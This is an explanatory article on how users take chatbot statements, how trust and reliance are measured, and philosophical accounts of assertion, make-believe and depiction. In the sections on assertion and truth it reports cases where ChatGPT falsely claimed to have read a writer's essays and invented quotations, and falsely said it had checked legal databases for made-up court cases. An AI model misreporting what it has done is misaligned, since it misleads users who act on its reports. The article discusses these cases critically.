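# How people take what AI chatbots say, and how their trust and reliance are measured

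## What stance, trust, reliance and calibration mean

A chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. The best-known ones, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults had used such a model in the week before its May survey, up from 52% in early 2025. Polls covered in ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) suggest that people are increasingly using chatbots even for questions about their own health.

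Suppose someone with a bad headache asks a chatbot whether a second tablet is safe, and it replies, "I'm fairly sure that dose is safe." The person can take this sentence in several ways. They may take it literally, as an assertion by something that is reporting its own confidence when it says "fairly sure". They may take it as make-believe, imagining that a helpful, pharmacist-like character says the line, without believing that anyone is speaking. Or they may treat it as an instrument's reading, like the number on a blood pressure monitor. The words are then output that tends to go with safe doses, and "fairly sure" marks a middling result.

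These ways of taking the output are called stances. A person may also hold a mixed stance, combining parts of several readings, switching between them, or never settling on one. Philosophers disagree about which description fits most users, and the next three sections discuss their accounts.

What people say about a system does not reliably show their stance toward it. A driver who says the satnav "thinks we're in the river" has made a mental state attribution, which means describing a system as thinking, knowing, wanting or feeling. Few such drivers believe that the satnav has thoughts. The same is true of users who tell a friend that the chatbot "thinks" the tablet is fine.

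### The speaker and the content

It is easy to confuse whether anyone means a statement with whether the statement is true. A parent believes a thermometer that reads 39 degrees, though the thermometer means nothing by it, and a family may not believe an uncle about his cold remedy even though he is sincere. Similarly, a user can think that no one means the chatbot's sentence about the dose and still take the tablet, or think the chatbot is completely sincere and not take it.

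The answers can still influence each other. Someone who hears "fairly sure" as a sincere report may count it as extra evidence, assuming that speakers usually have some idea how much they know. Someone who hears it as a character's line has no reason to do so, unless they have learned from experience that the chatbot's hedged replies are wrong more often. Experiments can test whether stance makes this difference in practice.

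A chatbot produces a phrase like "fairly sure" by the same process as the rest of its answer, which affects how much the phrase tells a reader about the answer's reliability. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of writing. They then train it further, on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results, so that it gives useful replies. When a question comes in, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Many current systems also search the web or generate long stretches of working before the answer, which gives them more to base it on. No separate component measures the model's confidence and reports it in the wording, although training can make the hedges match the real error rate more closely.

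Fluent wording from a chatbot is weak evidence of accuracy. A cue helps readers judge accuracy only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. A smooth, detailed explanation from a person is often such a cue, because someone who knows nothing about drug doses finds it hard to talk about them well. But a language model writes smoothly about nearly everything, including the things it gets wrong. Readers do not always allow for this. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which users given long written explanations tended to believe the plausible-sounding ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

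### Trust and reliance

Many researchers take their definitions of trust and reliance from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review published almost two decades before ChatGPT. It covers research on how people work with automated systems such as autopilots, navigation equipment and industrial controllers. It defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which in the case of a chatbot means acting on its output.

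Lee and See place trust and reliance in a chain borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs inform an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The person with the headache remembers that earlier answers were good (belief), expects this one to be good too (trust), means to take the tablet (intention) and takes it (reliance). Trust guides reliance without fully determining it, because other factors such as workload, lack of time or confidence in one's own judgement can also intervene.

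Not everyone uses "trust" this way. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Other researchers count following advice as a kind of trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, calls this "demonstrated" trust and distinguishes it from the "perceived" trust that people report in questionnaires. Keeping the word for the attitude lets researchers ask whether trust leads to reliance, which they can't do when a single measurement stands for both.

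People can rely on a source they do not trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but still thinks the adviser's recommendation is the best option available. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, heard something similar from graduate students about AI. One student called it terrible at maths but used it anyway, explaining, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

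Trust without reliance is just as common. A client may trust an adviser in general but conclude that a particular piece of advice is mistaken. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. In interviews by Pal and colleagues, students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help for fear of looking incompetent. Pal and colleagues suggest from this that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. Their eight interviews with computer science students show that a person can have one without the other, but cannot establish that the two are independent. "Reliance" in the interviews also often means turning to a source at all, which is broader than acting on a given answer.

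Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trust: performance (what the system does, and how dependably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Performance is close to the question about content. Purpose is closer to the question about the speaker, because it corresponds to the good will people look for in one another, including the lack of a motive to lie. But a machine's purpose can come entirely from its designers, so a user can trust a chatbot on this ground without supposing the chatbot means anything.

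Questionnaires often blend these grounds. Schemmer and colleagues measured trust with four statements, including one about reliable support and another reading "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." A participant who thinks the system is an excellent tool without a mind might agree strongly with the first and hesitate to agree with the second. Averaging the answers would then make that participant seem only moderately confident in the system's accuracy.

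### Appropriate reliance and calibrated trust

Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Lee and See describe both failures in people's use of older machines. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills refused automated controllers that could have helped them. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that when a task has only two possible answers, a person can decide correctly only by following right advice or overriding wrong advice. With more options, a person can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

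Researchers disagree about what counts as over-reliance. Suppose a person already believes, wrongly, that the second tablet is safe, and the chatbot gives the same wrong answer. Many studies would count this as over-reliance because the person ended up following bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term for people who had the right answer and gave it up, and they exclude cases where the advice merely confirms what the person thought.

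In both versions, over-reliance depends on how the case turned out, so it is a poor guide to whether the person was careless. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which have a pattern that people may learn to spot, from random errors, which have none. If all of a system's errors are random and it does better than the user on average, the user's best policy is to follow it every time. A user who does so will over-rely whenever the system is wrong, even though no other policy would have done better. People can tell right advice from wrong only when something in the advice, or in what they already know, reveals the error.

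Trust calibration concerns the attitude. It is the match between how reliable people take a system to be and how reliable it is. Lee and See speak of overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and of distrust when it falls short. (Engineers also call a model calibrated when its own stated confidence matches how often it is right. That is a property of the model, and a user's trust can be badly calibrated towards a model that has it.)

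Lee and See also define resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is how closely trust follows the particular function or moment. Suppose a chatbot does very well on common painkillers and badly on rare drug interactions. A user who trusts it moderately on both may be right about its overall record but trust it too little on painkillers and too much on interactions.

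Even calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. If a chatbot answers nine in ten dose questions correctly, and the user believes exactly that, the user's trust is calibrated, but it doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) observes that researchers nevertheless tend to measure trust and reliance in largely the same way, often by counting how frequently people follow the AI.

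Benk and Sokol also object that calibration presupposes a known right answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail who asks an AI tool for advice. The tool recommends the shorter path, which has no shelter, and the hiker gets caught there in a storm, slips and is hurt. The recommendation was accurate about distance, but distance was perhaps the wrong thing to ask about. The objection is strongest for personal and moral advice. It is weaker for the maximum dose of a common drug, which a pharmacist can look up, though what is safe still depends on the patient.

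### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of the evidence on reliance comes from one experimental design, which psychologists developed to study how people use advice from other people. The paper usually cited for it is Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The "judge" is the participant, who has to decide, and the "advisor" is the person or system that gives the advice.

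The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows how a trial runs. The task was to say whether a hotel review was genuine or fake.

1. The participant reads the review with no advice on the screen.
2. The participant classifies it as genuine or fake and rates their confidence on a seven-point scale.
3. The AI's verdict appears, for instance that the review is fake. For half the participants, highlighting also shows which words weighed most in the verdict.
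4. The participant keeps or changes the answer and rates their confidence again.

Each of the 200 participants did this for 16 reviews, after two practice rounds with feedback. They received a fixed payment plus 12 cents for every correct decision. They got no feedback during the main task, and answered questions about trust at the end.

The first answer lets researchers tell whether the AI's advice changed a participant's mind or only matched what the participant already thought. With both answers and the correct one, researchers can compute the measures of reliance that a later section explains. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this order of answer, advice and second answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) used it in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* with advice from the language model GPT-4o on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. They argue that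 showing the advice alongside the question gives participants less reason to engage, and so can artificially increase over-reliance.

Studies differ in how they present advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had some participants read advice from several AIs in turn, and checked that they had read it by asking which features each AI had highlighted. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed advice only when it contradicted a participant's first answer, after a small trial in which nobody changed an answer that the advice confirmed. This saves time, but participants know that any advice they see contradicts their answer.

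Researchers usually also choose how often the advice is wrong. The model behind the hotel-review study was right 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues picked the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them, and told participants nothing specific about its accuracy. Researchers need plenty of errors to see how people handle them. As a result, the amount of over-reliance in such a study is a poor guide to how often people follow wrong advice in daily life, where errors may be much rarer.

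The setting differs from ordinary chatbot use in other ways. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies of advice, mostly between people, and found that laboratory participants typically receive advice from an anonymous source, whether they want it or not, and decide within minutes. The person with the headache went looking for advice and probably had no first answer to defend. Having to commit to an answer before seeing advice may make people more critical of the advice, or more stubborn.

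Researchers also can't tell a participant's stance from the two answers. Someone who switches from "genuine" to "fake" may have deferred to the chatbot as a speaker, played along with it as a character, or treated it as a measuring instrument, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. To find out which, researchers have to ask the participant, or vary how they present the advice and see whether behaviour changes.

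## The view that chatbot statements are taken as assertions

To assert something is to put it forward as true, as a doctor does when telling a patient "it's cancer". On the literal reading, users take a chatbot's statements as assertions. They ask a question, get a declarative sentence back, challenge it if it looks odd and otherwise act on it. People treat testimony, or what another person tells them, in much the same way.

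A conversation from 2025 shows how closely an exchange with a chatbot can resemble one with a person. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and later published the conversation, which Stone and Stojnić (2026) analyse in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. When ChatGPT offered to pick out the strongest pieces, Guinzburg asked how it would know. It replied that it would read them as an editor would. Later she grew suspicious and asked whether it was actually reading them. It answered that it was, "every word", and attributed lines to her that she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays. Guinzburg asked the questions people ask a human adviser whose word they have begun to doubt.

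Other uses fit the literal reading less well. The columnist Ezra Klein wrote that GPT-5 had "found" him almost a dozen children's camps, all of them real. Stone and Stojnić point out that people also say a search or a medical test "found" something. Klein's story depends on the camps existing, but it doesn't require GPT-5 to be a speaker who vouched for them.

Users may take chatbot statements as assertions even if chatbots cannot assert, just as a caller may mistake a recording for a live voice. A later section covers the surveys and experiments on how users take these statements, including those on whether people say that a chatbot lies. Whether chatbots can assert also matters to users. If they cannot, then a user who believes an answer because they think the chatbot vouched for it has made a mistake, even if the answer is right.

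### What assertion requires

Saying a meaningful sentence is not enough to assert it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give the example of someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence is true and the speaker understands it, but they have not asserted it. Philosophers have three main accounts of what else assertion requires.

One account, from the philosopher Paul Grice, appeals to the speaker's intentions. Suppose a pharmacist tells a customer that a second tablet is safe. On Grice's account the pharmacist must intend three things:

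1. that the customer come to believe the tablet is safe;
2. that the customer recognise this intention;
3. that the customer believe it partly because of recognising the intention.

A pharmacist who just leaves the leaflet open at the right page may have the first intention, but has not told the customer anything.

Another view, an influential one according to Marsili's *The definition of assertion*, is that anyone who asserts something commits to its truth. Other people can then expect the speaker to defend the claim, give reasons for it, and withdraw it if it turns out to have no support.

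On the third account, assertion is a practice governed by its own rule, much as chess is governed by its rules. Some philosophers think people may assert only what they know, while others require only belief, justification or truth. Liars still make assertions when they break the rule, which is why others can criticise them for breaking it. But the rule has to apply to the speaker, which may require the speaker to understand it, accept it or be answerable to others for breaking it.

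A chatbot might come close to meeting the conditions of one of these accounts of assertion and fall far short of another's. In the talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili uses this to explain why people feel both that chatbots assert and that they don't.

### How much of this chatbots meet

To be an assertion, a statement must at least mean something, and some philosophers think chatbot outputs don't. *The Outputs of LLMs are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) takes this position, and *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) calls the outputs literally meaningless as part of an account of make-believe that the next section covers. The usual reasoning is that meaningful language requires an intention to communicate, which chatbots seem to lack.

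Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots may have no such intentions, but argue that their sentences still have meaning. They say that social conventions and fairly mechanical processing help give human sentences their meaning, and that even people's words can differ from what they had in mind. So when Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. Critics of chatbots also rely on these sentences having meaning. Guinzburg could accuse ChatGPT of inventing quotations only because its sentences meant something false about her essays. Stone and Stojnić deliberately set aside whether Claude itself means anything, so their argument supports taking the words in their ordinary sense but gives no reason to think that anyone vouches for them.

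Williams and Bayne offer three reasons to take seriously the stronger claim that chatbots assert. First, they draw on *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025), which argues that a model trained only to predict text produces sentences whose function is at most to be probable, while further training for correctness may give its sentences the function of describing the world. Second, chatbots switch between answering, joking, quoting and telling stories. A false sentence is a fault in an answer about history but not in a short story, so users already distinguish outputs that present something as fact. Third, chatbots behave somewhat like people who have made a claim. They produce defences and explanations when challenged, mostly avoid contradicting themselves, and retract statements.

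Butlin and Viebahn conclude that current chatbots do not assert. They think that a speaker who makes assertions must also be open to sanction by its listeners. This means that listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to their judgements of it, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can track how often a chatbot is right, and training on human ratings arguably makes some models sensitive to such judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a chatbot, since that would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something.

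They illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting bad readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. Users track its accuracy and it responds to their reports, yet it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it. The example is persuasive, but the condition has an odd consequence. If two chatbots gave the same answers with the same accuracy, but only one had something to lose, only that one would be asserting. A user could not tell which one it was from the conversation.

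According to Williams and Bayne, denying that chatbots make assertions leaves unexplained why they seem to, while saying that they do means answering several serious objections. Besides raising the problem of sanctions, critics say that chatbots don't understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, and can't keep track of what a listener thinks. Williams and Bayne reject the suggestion that users merely pretend that chatbots assert things, partly because they think this makes chatbots too much like calculators.

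Williams and Bayne's solution is to treat assertion as a matter of degree. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day is doing something like telling them where she went. But she may only half understand the word, has a limited grasp of other minds, and has no reputation to lose. Williams and Bayne call this "proto-assertion" and put chatbots in the same category, though with a different mix of strengths. For example, a chatbot may understand many concepts better than a toddler does. They exclude the self-cleaning thermometer because it cannot explain its readings, switch between kinds of speech, or do most of the other things that go with asserting.

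Williams and Bayne quote two philosophers, Green and Michel, who doubt that something can be partly a speech act, since promising and betting seem to be all or nothing. The toddler example is a good reply, because it is hard to name the day on which a child starts asserting. It is less clear what a listener should do with a proto-assertion. An adult who believes what the toddler says relies heavily on background knowledge, such as the fact that her nursery had planned a trip. People often ask a chatbot because they lack such knowledge.

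### Responsibility, truth and cooperation

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr asks who is responsible for a false statement. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sunday is responsible to that friend, not to the public, for the truth of the statement. If it is false, the friend can demand an apology or an excuse. When a chatbot makes the same mistake, the user looks for someone to hold responsible and finds nobody suitable.

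The company is an obvious candidate for who is responsible for a chatbot's statements, with the chatbot speaking on its behalf. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for the request. Löhr agrees that this works for orders. If a shopping assistant sends socks when someone wanted chocolate, the shop should apologize. But he thinks it fails for most of what a chatbot says. He imagines a future home assistant that learns from its owner and wrongly reports that the sun is shining. Its maker did not control or foresee that statement, and had warned the owner to expect errors while the device learned.

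In Löhr's example, the company can easily excuse itself because the owner agreed to a year of mistakes. A hospital that gave patients a chatbot for questions about doses, and told them to follow it, could not excuse itself so easily. Williams and Bayne make a similar concession for a police department that endorses everything its system issues. They add that this doesn't help with general-purpose chatbots, where no one has endorsed the particular answer. In those cases, Löhr thinks we must either extend our idea of responsibility to the chatbot, which he prefers, or admit that we have no words for what it is doing.

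Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots' apologies have the form of an apology because they echo what people say, but that chatbots are probably not the kind of agent that can apologise. If so, a chatbot's retractions are weaker evidence of commitment than they look. A retraction can correct the record without anyone accepting blame for the error. In a keynote talk, the linguist David Schlangen (2025) drew the broader conclusion that chatbots produce only "loose talk", because assertion requires a person and chatbots are not persons.

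Another objection is that chatbots are indifferent to truth. Several philosophers call chatbot output "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. This differs from lying, because liars pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbot sentences can only be bullshit. On his account, a chatbot has a model of how people talk but no independent model of what they are talking about, and telling it to be truthful only adds words to the prompt. He cites two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no means of doing.

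Magnus's claim that there is nothing inside a chatbot but a model of talk is too strong. Williams and Bayne describe experiments by Marks and Tegmark on two of Meta's Llama language models. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This falls short of caring about truth, and researchers dispute whether such states count as beliefs, but the models do track more than wording. Magnus also took his examples from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and many current chatbots can search for sources. But Guinzburg's conversation shows that a chatbot that can open links may still say it has opened one when it hasn't.

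Calling chatbot statements bullshit, in the sense that they are produced without concern for truth, does not show that chatbots fail to assert. A politician who makes up a statistic without caring whether it is right has still asserted it, and voters can hold that against them. Indifference to truth also doesn't settle whether to believe an answer, since people can rely on a thermometer even though it has no concern for truth.

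Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that chatbots don't pass on knowledge in the way that is essential to assertion. When assertion goes well, the speaker knows what the listener wants to find out and tries to get it right for them. Almotahari calls this attitude "discursive respect" and argues that listeners owe it in return, because accepting it without returning it would be free riding. But a user who closes the browser tab halfway through a chatbot's answer wrongs nobody, whereas walking away from a person mid-answer is rude. He concludes from this that the chatbot had no discursive respect for the user.

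Almotahari responds to an argument by the philosophers Freiman and Miller, who ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker, given that passengers learn from both in the same way. He replies that passengers learn from the two in different ways, because only the employee is cooperating with them.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what users owe a chatbot to what the chatbot has. Almotahari links the duty to respect a conversational partner to vulnerability, the capacity to be harmed by disrespect. A system might reliably adjust its answers to what the user needs to know and still have no feelings to hurt. Closing the tab would then be harmless even though the system had cooperated. Almotahari would say that such a system cooperates only in a thin sense, and he reserves "assertion" for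 the full sense. He does not deny that people can learn things from chatbots, perhaps as they learn the time from a reliable clock.

### Reading output like an instrument

People who take the instrument view read a chatbot as they would read a clock. The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell people things, from indicators, which people can use to work things out. On the instrument view, a chatbot is an indicator, and its answers can be evidence even though no one has claimed anything. In a related proposal, which Magnus discusses, the psychologist Eunice Yiu and colleagues compare chatbots to writing, print and libraries, as technologies that pass information from one group of people to another.

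Neither comparison fits exactly. Unlike a library book, a chatbot may produce a sentence that no author ever asserted. Nor does its output respond to a single quantity, as a thermometer responds to temperature. Magnus's deeper complaint is that treating a chatbot as a speaker or a library presupposes that its output is or could be worth believing. He asks whether a chatbot deserves even the modest trust he gives a shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock.

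To find out, he tries five ways people ordinarily judge a source. He argues that a chatbot has no authority because it has no concern for truth. Its expert style doesn't show that an answer is reliable, since it writes that way on any topic. Checking plausibility gives people good reason to reject some answers but little reason to accept the rest, because the chatbot doesn't reliably indicate when it is guessing. Comparing several chatbots adds little if they share the same faults, and someone who also consults ordinary sources may see little point in having asked the chatbot.

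The remaining method is to test a source on what one already knows and, if it passes, trust it on the rest. Magnus tried this with the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure thesis in the philosophy of science. ChatGPT explained the well-known argument behind the thesis fairly well. But when asked about the thesis itself, it sometimes credited William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, getting two of the three names wrong. Human experts rarely become unreliable exactly where the questioner's knowledge runs out, but a chatbot easily can, because the well-known topics that people can check are also the ones on which it has the most text to learn from.

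Magnus also thinks a general accuracy figure for chatbots would mean little, because accuracy varies with the product, the version, the topic and the wording of the question. This is a good argument against a single figure for everything, but someone could still test one version on one kind of question, such as the maximum doses of common painkillers, and retest when the version changes. Few users could do this themselves, so under the instrument view they depend in practice on whoever publishes the results.

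### When belief in an answer is justified

Philosophers disagree about when a listener may believe even a person's testimony. Some hold that the listener may accept what a speaker says unless there is a reason for doubt. Others think the listener always needs independent grounds, such as the speaker's record. On the first view, the person with the headache may believe the chatbot's "that dose is safe" by default if chatbots make assertions, but not if they only produce sentences that sound like testimony. On the second view, the person needs evidence that the chatbot is reliable either way, so it matters little whether chatbots assert.

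When an organisation vouches for its chatbot's answers, as the imagined hospital does, a user can rely on the organisation's word, and the user's belief is as well founded as the organisation's grounds for vouching. A proto-assertion gives the user less to rely on. Williams and Bayne do not say how much credit it deserves, but if it should be treated like a toddler's, a listener should draw on other knowledge wherever the speaker's abilities are uneven.

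On both Almotahari's view and the instrument view, justification for believing a chatbot comes from its reliability on that sort of question, and its apparent sincerity adds nothing. Magnus applies a rule about instruments from the sociologist Harry Collins, which means that people should not trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly. Such a reason is often easy to get for a claim about a painkiller's maximum dose, because the dose is printed on the packet. Magnus would then ask what use the chatbot was. Sometimes it was useful because it found the thing to check, as it did with Klein's camps.

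## The view that users are taking part in make-believe

Fictionalists about chatbots think that most people who question, thank and argue with chatbots are pretending. These users imagine that someone is answering them, and respond to that someone, while knowing that they are using software, just as children who pretend that the carpet is lava jump from chair to chair without expecting to get burned. On this view, most users need not be making a mistake when they talk to chatbots this way, even if chatbots cannot assert anything.

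### Walton's account of make-believe

Fictionalists take their main ideas from the philosopher Kendall Walton, whose *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) treats novels, paintings and plays as props in games like those children play. On his account, something is fictional when the players of a game are supposed to imagine it. If children agree that the carpet is lava, anyone who joins in is supposed to imagine lava too, and a child who strolls across the carpet is playing badly. This doesn't make the lava real in some other world. Mallory, who applies Walton's theory to chatbots, says that fictional truth is not a kind of truth, just as a fake Bruegel is not a kind of Bruegel.

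A prop is a real thing whose features help settle what players are to imagine. Because the Sherlock Holmes stories use the real Baker Street, readers are to imagine that Holmes lived near Regent's Park, whether or not Conan Doyle wrote that he did. An object can be a prop even if no one made it for that purpose, as when an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana. Walton also describes cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story about three bears. People could laugh or cry at the story while knowing that no one wrote it. Chatbot text could serve as a prop in the same way, even if no one means anything by it.

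Players usually care about the story. When they pretend the carpet is lava, they are interested in the carpet only because of its role in the game. Walton calls these games content-oriented. People can also play to learn about the real objects, which Walton (2013), in *Prop Oriented Make-Believe, Metaphor, Fictionalism*, calls prop-oriented make-believe. For example, someone who asks where in Italy the town of Crotone is might be told that it is on the arch of the Italian boot. They imagine Italy as a boot and find the arch, which tells them where to look on a map, but they don't believe that Italy is a boot.

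Caldarola and Plebani (2016) describe the kind of rule that makes this possible, which has the form "p if and only if, according to the pretence, q". For example, p could be that Crotone lies on a certain stretch of Italy's southern coast, and q that it lies on the arch of a boot. Since p is true exactly when q is true in the pretence, a speaker who says q within the game can tell a listener p.

### Mallory's case for fictionalism

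Mallory begins with three arguments that chatbot output has no literal meaning. Each names something that meaning requires and says that chatbots lack it.

- Externalists hold that a word refers to something because its users stand in the right causal or social relations to it. A chatbot's training text came from people who stood in those relations. But on one version of the view, each speaker must intend to repeat the word as others have used it, and a chatbot intends nothing.
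- Intentionalists give the usual argument that chatbots have no intention to communicate. Some of them explain meaning through beliefs or commitments instead, which they say chatbots also lack.
- Conventionalists say that meaningful speech involves following conventions, and that nobody follows a convention unless they could do otherwise. Driving on the left is a convention, but a heart's pumping blood is not. If a chatbot can only do what its program makes it do, its output is more like the heartbeat.

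Stone and Stojnić's defence of the ordinary meaning of chatbot sentences directly challenges these arguments. But a fictionalist could give these arguments up. A user might take "Madrid is the capital of Spain" to mean what it normally means, and pretend only that someone is telling them so.

Mallory sets two conditions for any account of chatbot speech. It must fit how people deal with chatbots, which rules out the view that people treat the output as gibberish. It must also explain how people can learn from chatbots, for example when someone asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou".

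He most wants to reject the view that users are deluded. The argument for that view is that chatbot speech is meaningless, so people who find meaning in it are deluded. The standard example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. As a therapist called DOCTOR, it turned people's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

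Mallory replies that people don't hold beliefs in isolation. If the secretary had really believed that DOCTOR was an intelligent being, she should also have believed that she was among the first humans to meet a new form of life, and that it was mainly interested in her relationships. She might have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory admits that Weizenbaum was there and he wasn't, but he thinks it more likely that she was absorbed as a theatregoer is, and did not want a colleague watching while she typed about private matters.

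The story is better evidence against delusion than for make-believe. Someone writing in a diary may also want a colleague to leave the room, without imagining a listener. Mallory argues more generally that either humanity is suffering a mass delusion about chatbots or people are make-believing, and that make-believe is more plausible. But some users may have no settled view of what they are talking to, and others may read the answers as they would read search results.

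Mallory doesn't claim that everyone is pretending. People who argue with a bot on Twitter, thinking it is a person, are mistaken. He also mentions the controversy over LaMDA, a Google language model that Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, declared conscious in 2022.

### From the game to a belief

A user who asks Siri when a film starts may later tell a friend, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm." If Siri is a fictional character, this is literally false, because no one said anything. Yet the friend still learns when the film starts. Mallory explains how this works in steps.

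1. The user asks when the film starts. Within the game they are questioning Siri, and outside it they are giving input to a program.
2. The program looks up the cinema's listings and produces the words "The film is on at 8pm." These words are the prop.
3. The prop calls on the user to imagine that Siri has told them the film is on at 8pm.
4. The user removes the pretence and keeps whatever answers the question. Mallory borrows a method for this from the philosophers Daniel Hoek and Stephen Yablo, called exculpature. It takes what someone said, the false assumption behind it (that Siri says things) and the question at issue (when the film starts), and works out what the statement contributes to answering that question. Here that is simply that the film starts at 8pm.
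5. If the user has reason to think that the program reports listings correctly, they believe this and set off at half past seven.

The user never believes that Siri speaks, but their belief about the film is an ordinary one, which they will act on and which can turn out false. Similarly, the person with the headache can pretend that a pharmacist-like character is talking while sincerely believing that the second tablet is safe.

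The fifth step shows where the comparison with Crotone stops. In the boot game, the prop is Italy itself, so learning about the prop is learning geography. Siri's words are also a prop, but they directly reveal only what the program produced. The user can learn about the cinema from them only if the program's output is linked to the cinema. A Ouija board has no such link, so people can play a very similar question-and-answer game with it and learn nothing.

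Mallory accepts this. He says that how far to trust a chatbot depends on things like its training data and whether it favours true sentences over false ones, and he leaves a full theory of that to others. His account explains how someone can believe a chatbot's answer without believing that there is a speaker behind it, but not when they should believe the answer.

The make-believe view also brings chatbots close to instruments. Mallory's simplest case is a pocket calculator. He counts it as prop-oriented make-believe when people "ask" the calculator for a sum and read the marks on its screen as numerals, although it knows nothing about numbers. Williams and Bayne objected that pretence would make chatbots too much like calculators, but for Mallory the resemblance is part of his argument. However, "make-believe" then covers cases that involve very little imagining. Most people who type 1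 + 1 do not picture anybody working out the answer. If asking a chatbot for a film time is no more imaginative than that, the make-believe view is hard to tell apart from the instrument view.

### Robots as depictions

Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, reached a similar view from the psychology of communication. To explain how people can chat with a robot as if it were a person while knowing that it is a machine, they propose that people treat the robot as a depiction, like a puppet or a statue. They also propose that depictions involve three "scenes", using Michelangelo's *David* as their example.

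- The base scene is the raw material, an irregular piece of marble more than five metres tall, standing on a block.
- The depiction proper consists of the features that viewers take as representing something. They count the shape of the muscular man but leave out the block he stands on. A nearby sign tells them that he is David.
- The scene depicted is what viewers are to imagine, namely the biblical David getting ready to attack Goliath.

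The parts correspond. A piece of marble serves as a prop for a hand, and the prop stands for David's hand. Viewers can think about the marble, the prop or David's hand, and switch between them.

Clark and Fischer find this switching in a recorded encounter between a drinks-serving robot called Smooth and three Danish adults. One of the adults, whom they call Beth, took a glass of water from the robot. When it said "Cheers!" in English, she lifted her glass, said "Cheers" back and laughed. Then she tilted her head towards a friend and spoke to him in Danish, which would have been very rude in front of a person. She also ignored the fact that Smooth had no arms to raise a glass with. Her behaviour is hard to explain if she took Smooth for a real guest, but people often treat puppets this way.

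Clark and Fischer count virtual assistants as depictions too, so their account extends to chatbots. The base scene might be computers and lit pixels, the depiction text in a chat window under a name, and the depicted character a knowledgeable assistant. When a user is annoyed that the assistant "won't listen" and a minute later wonders whether the server is down, their attention has moved from the character to the machinery.

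People also recognise that someone is responsible for the robot, such as its designers, makers or owners. Clark and Fischer (2023) distinguish people who act on their own authority from people who act for someone else, called the principal, in *On depicting social agents*, their reply to critics. For example, Susan acts for Goldberg's Bakery when she serves customers at work, and for herself once she goes home. A robot that tells a shopper that the bathroom is in aisle 13 likewise acts for the shop. The shopper may imagine a helpful concierge, but can complain to the shop if the answer is wrong.

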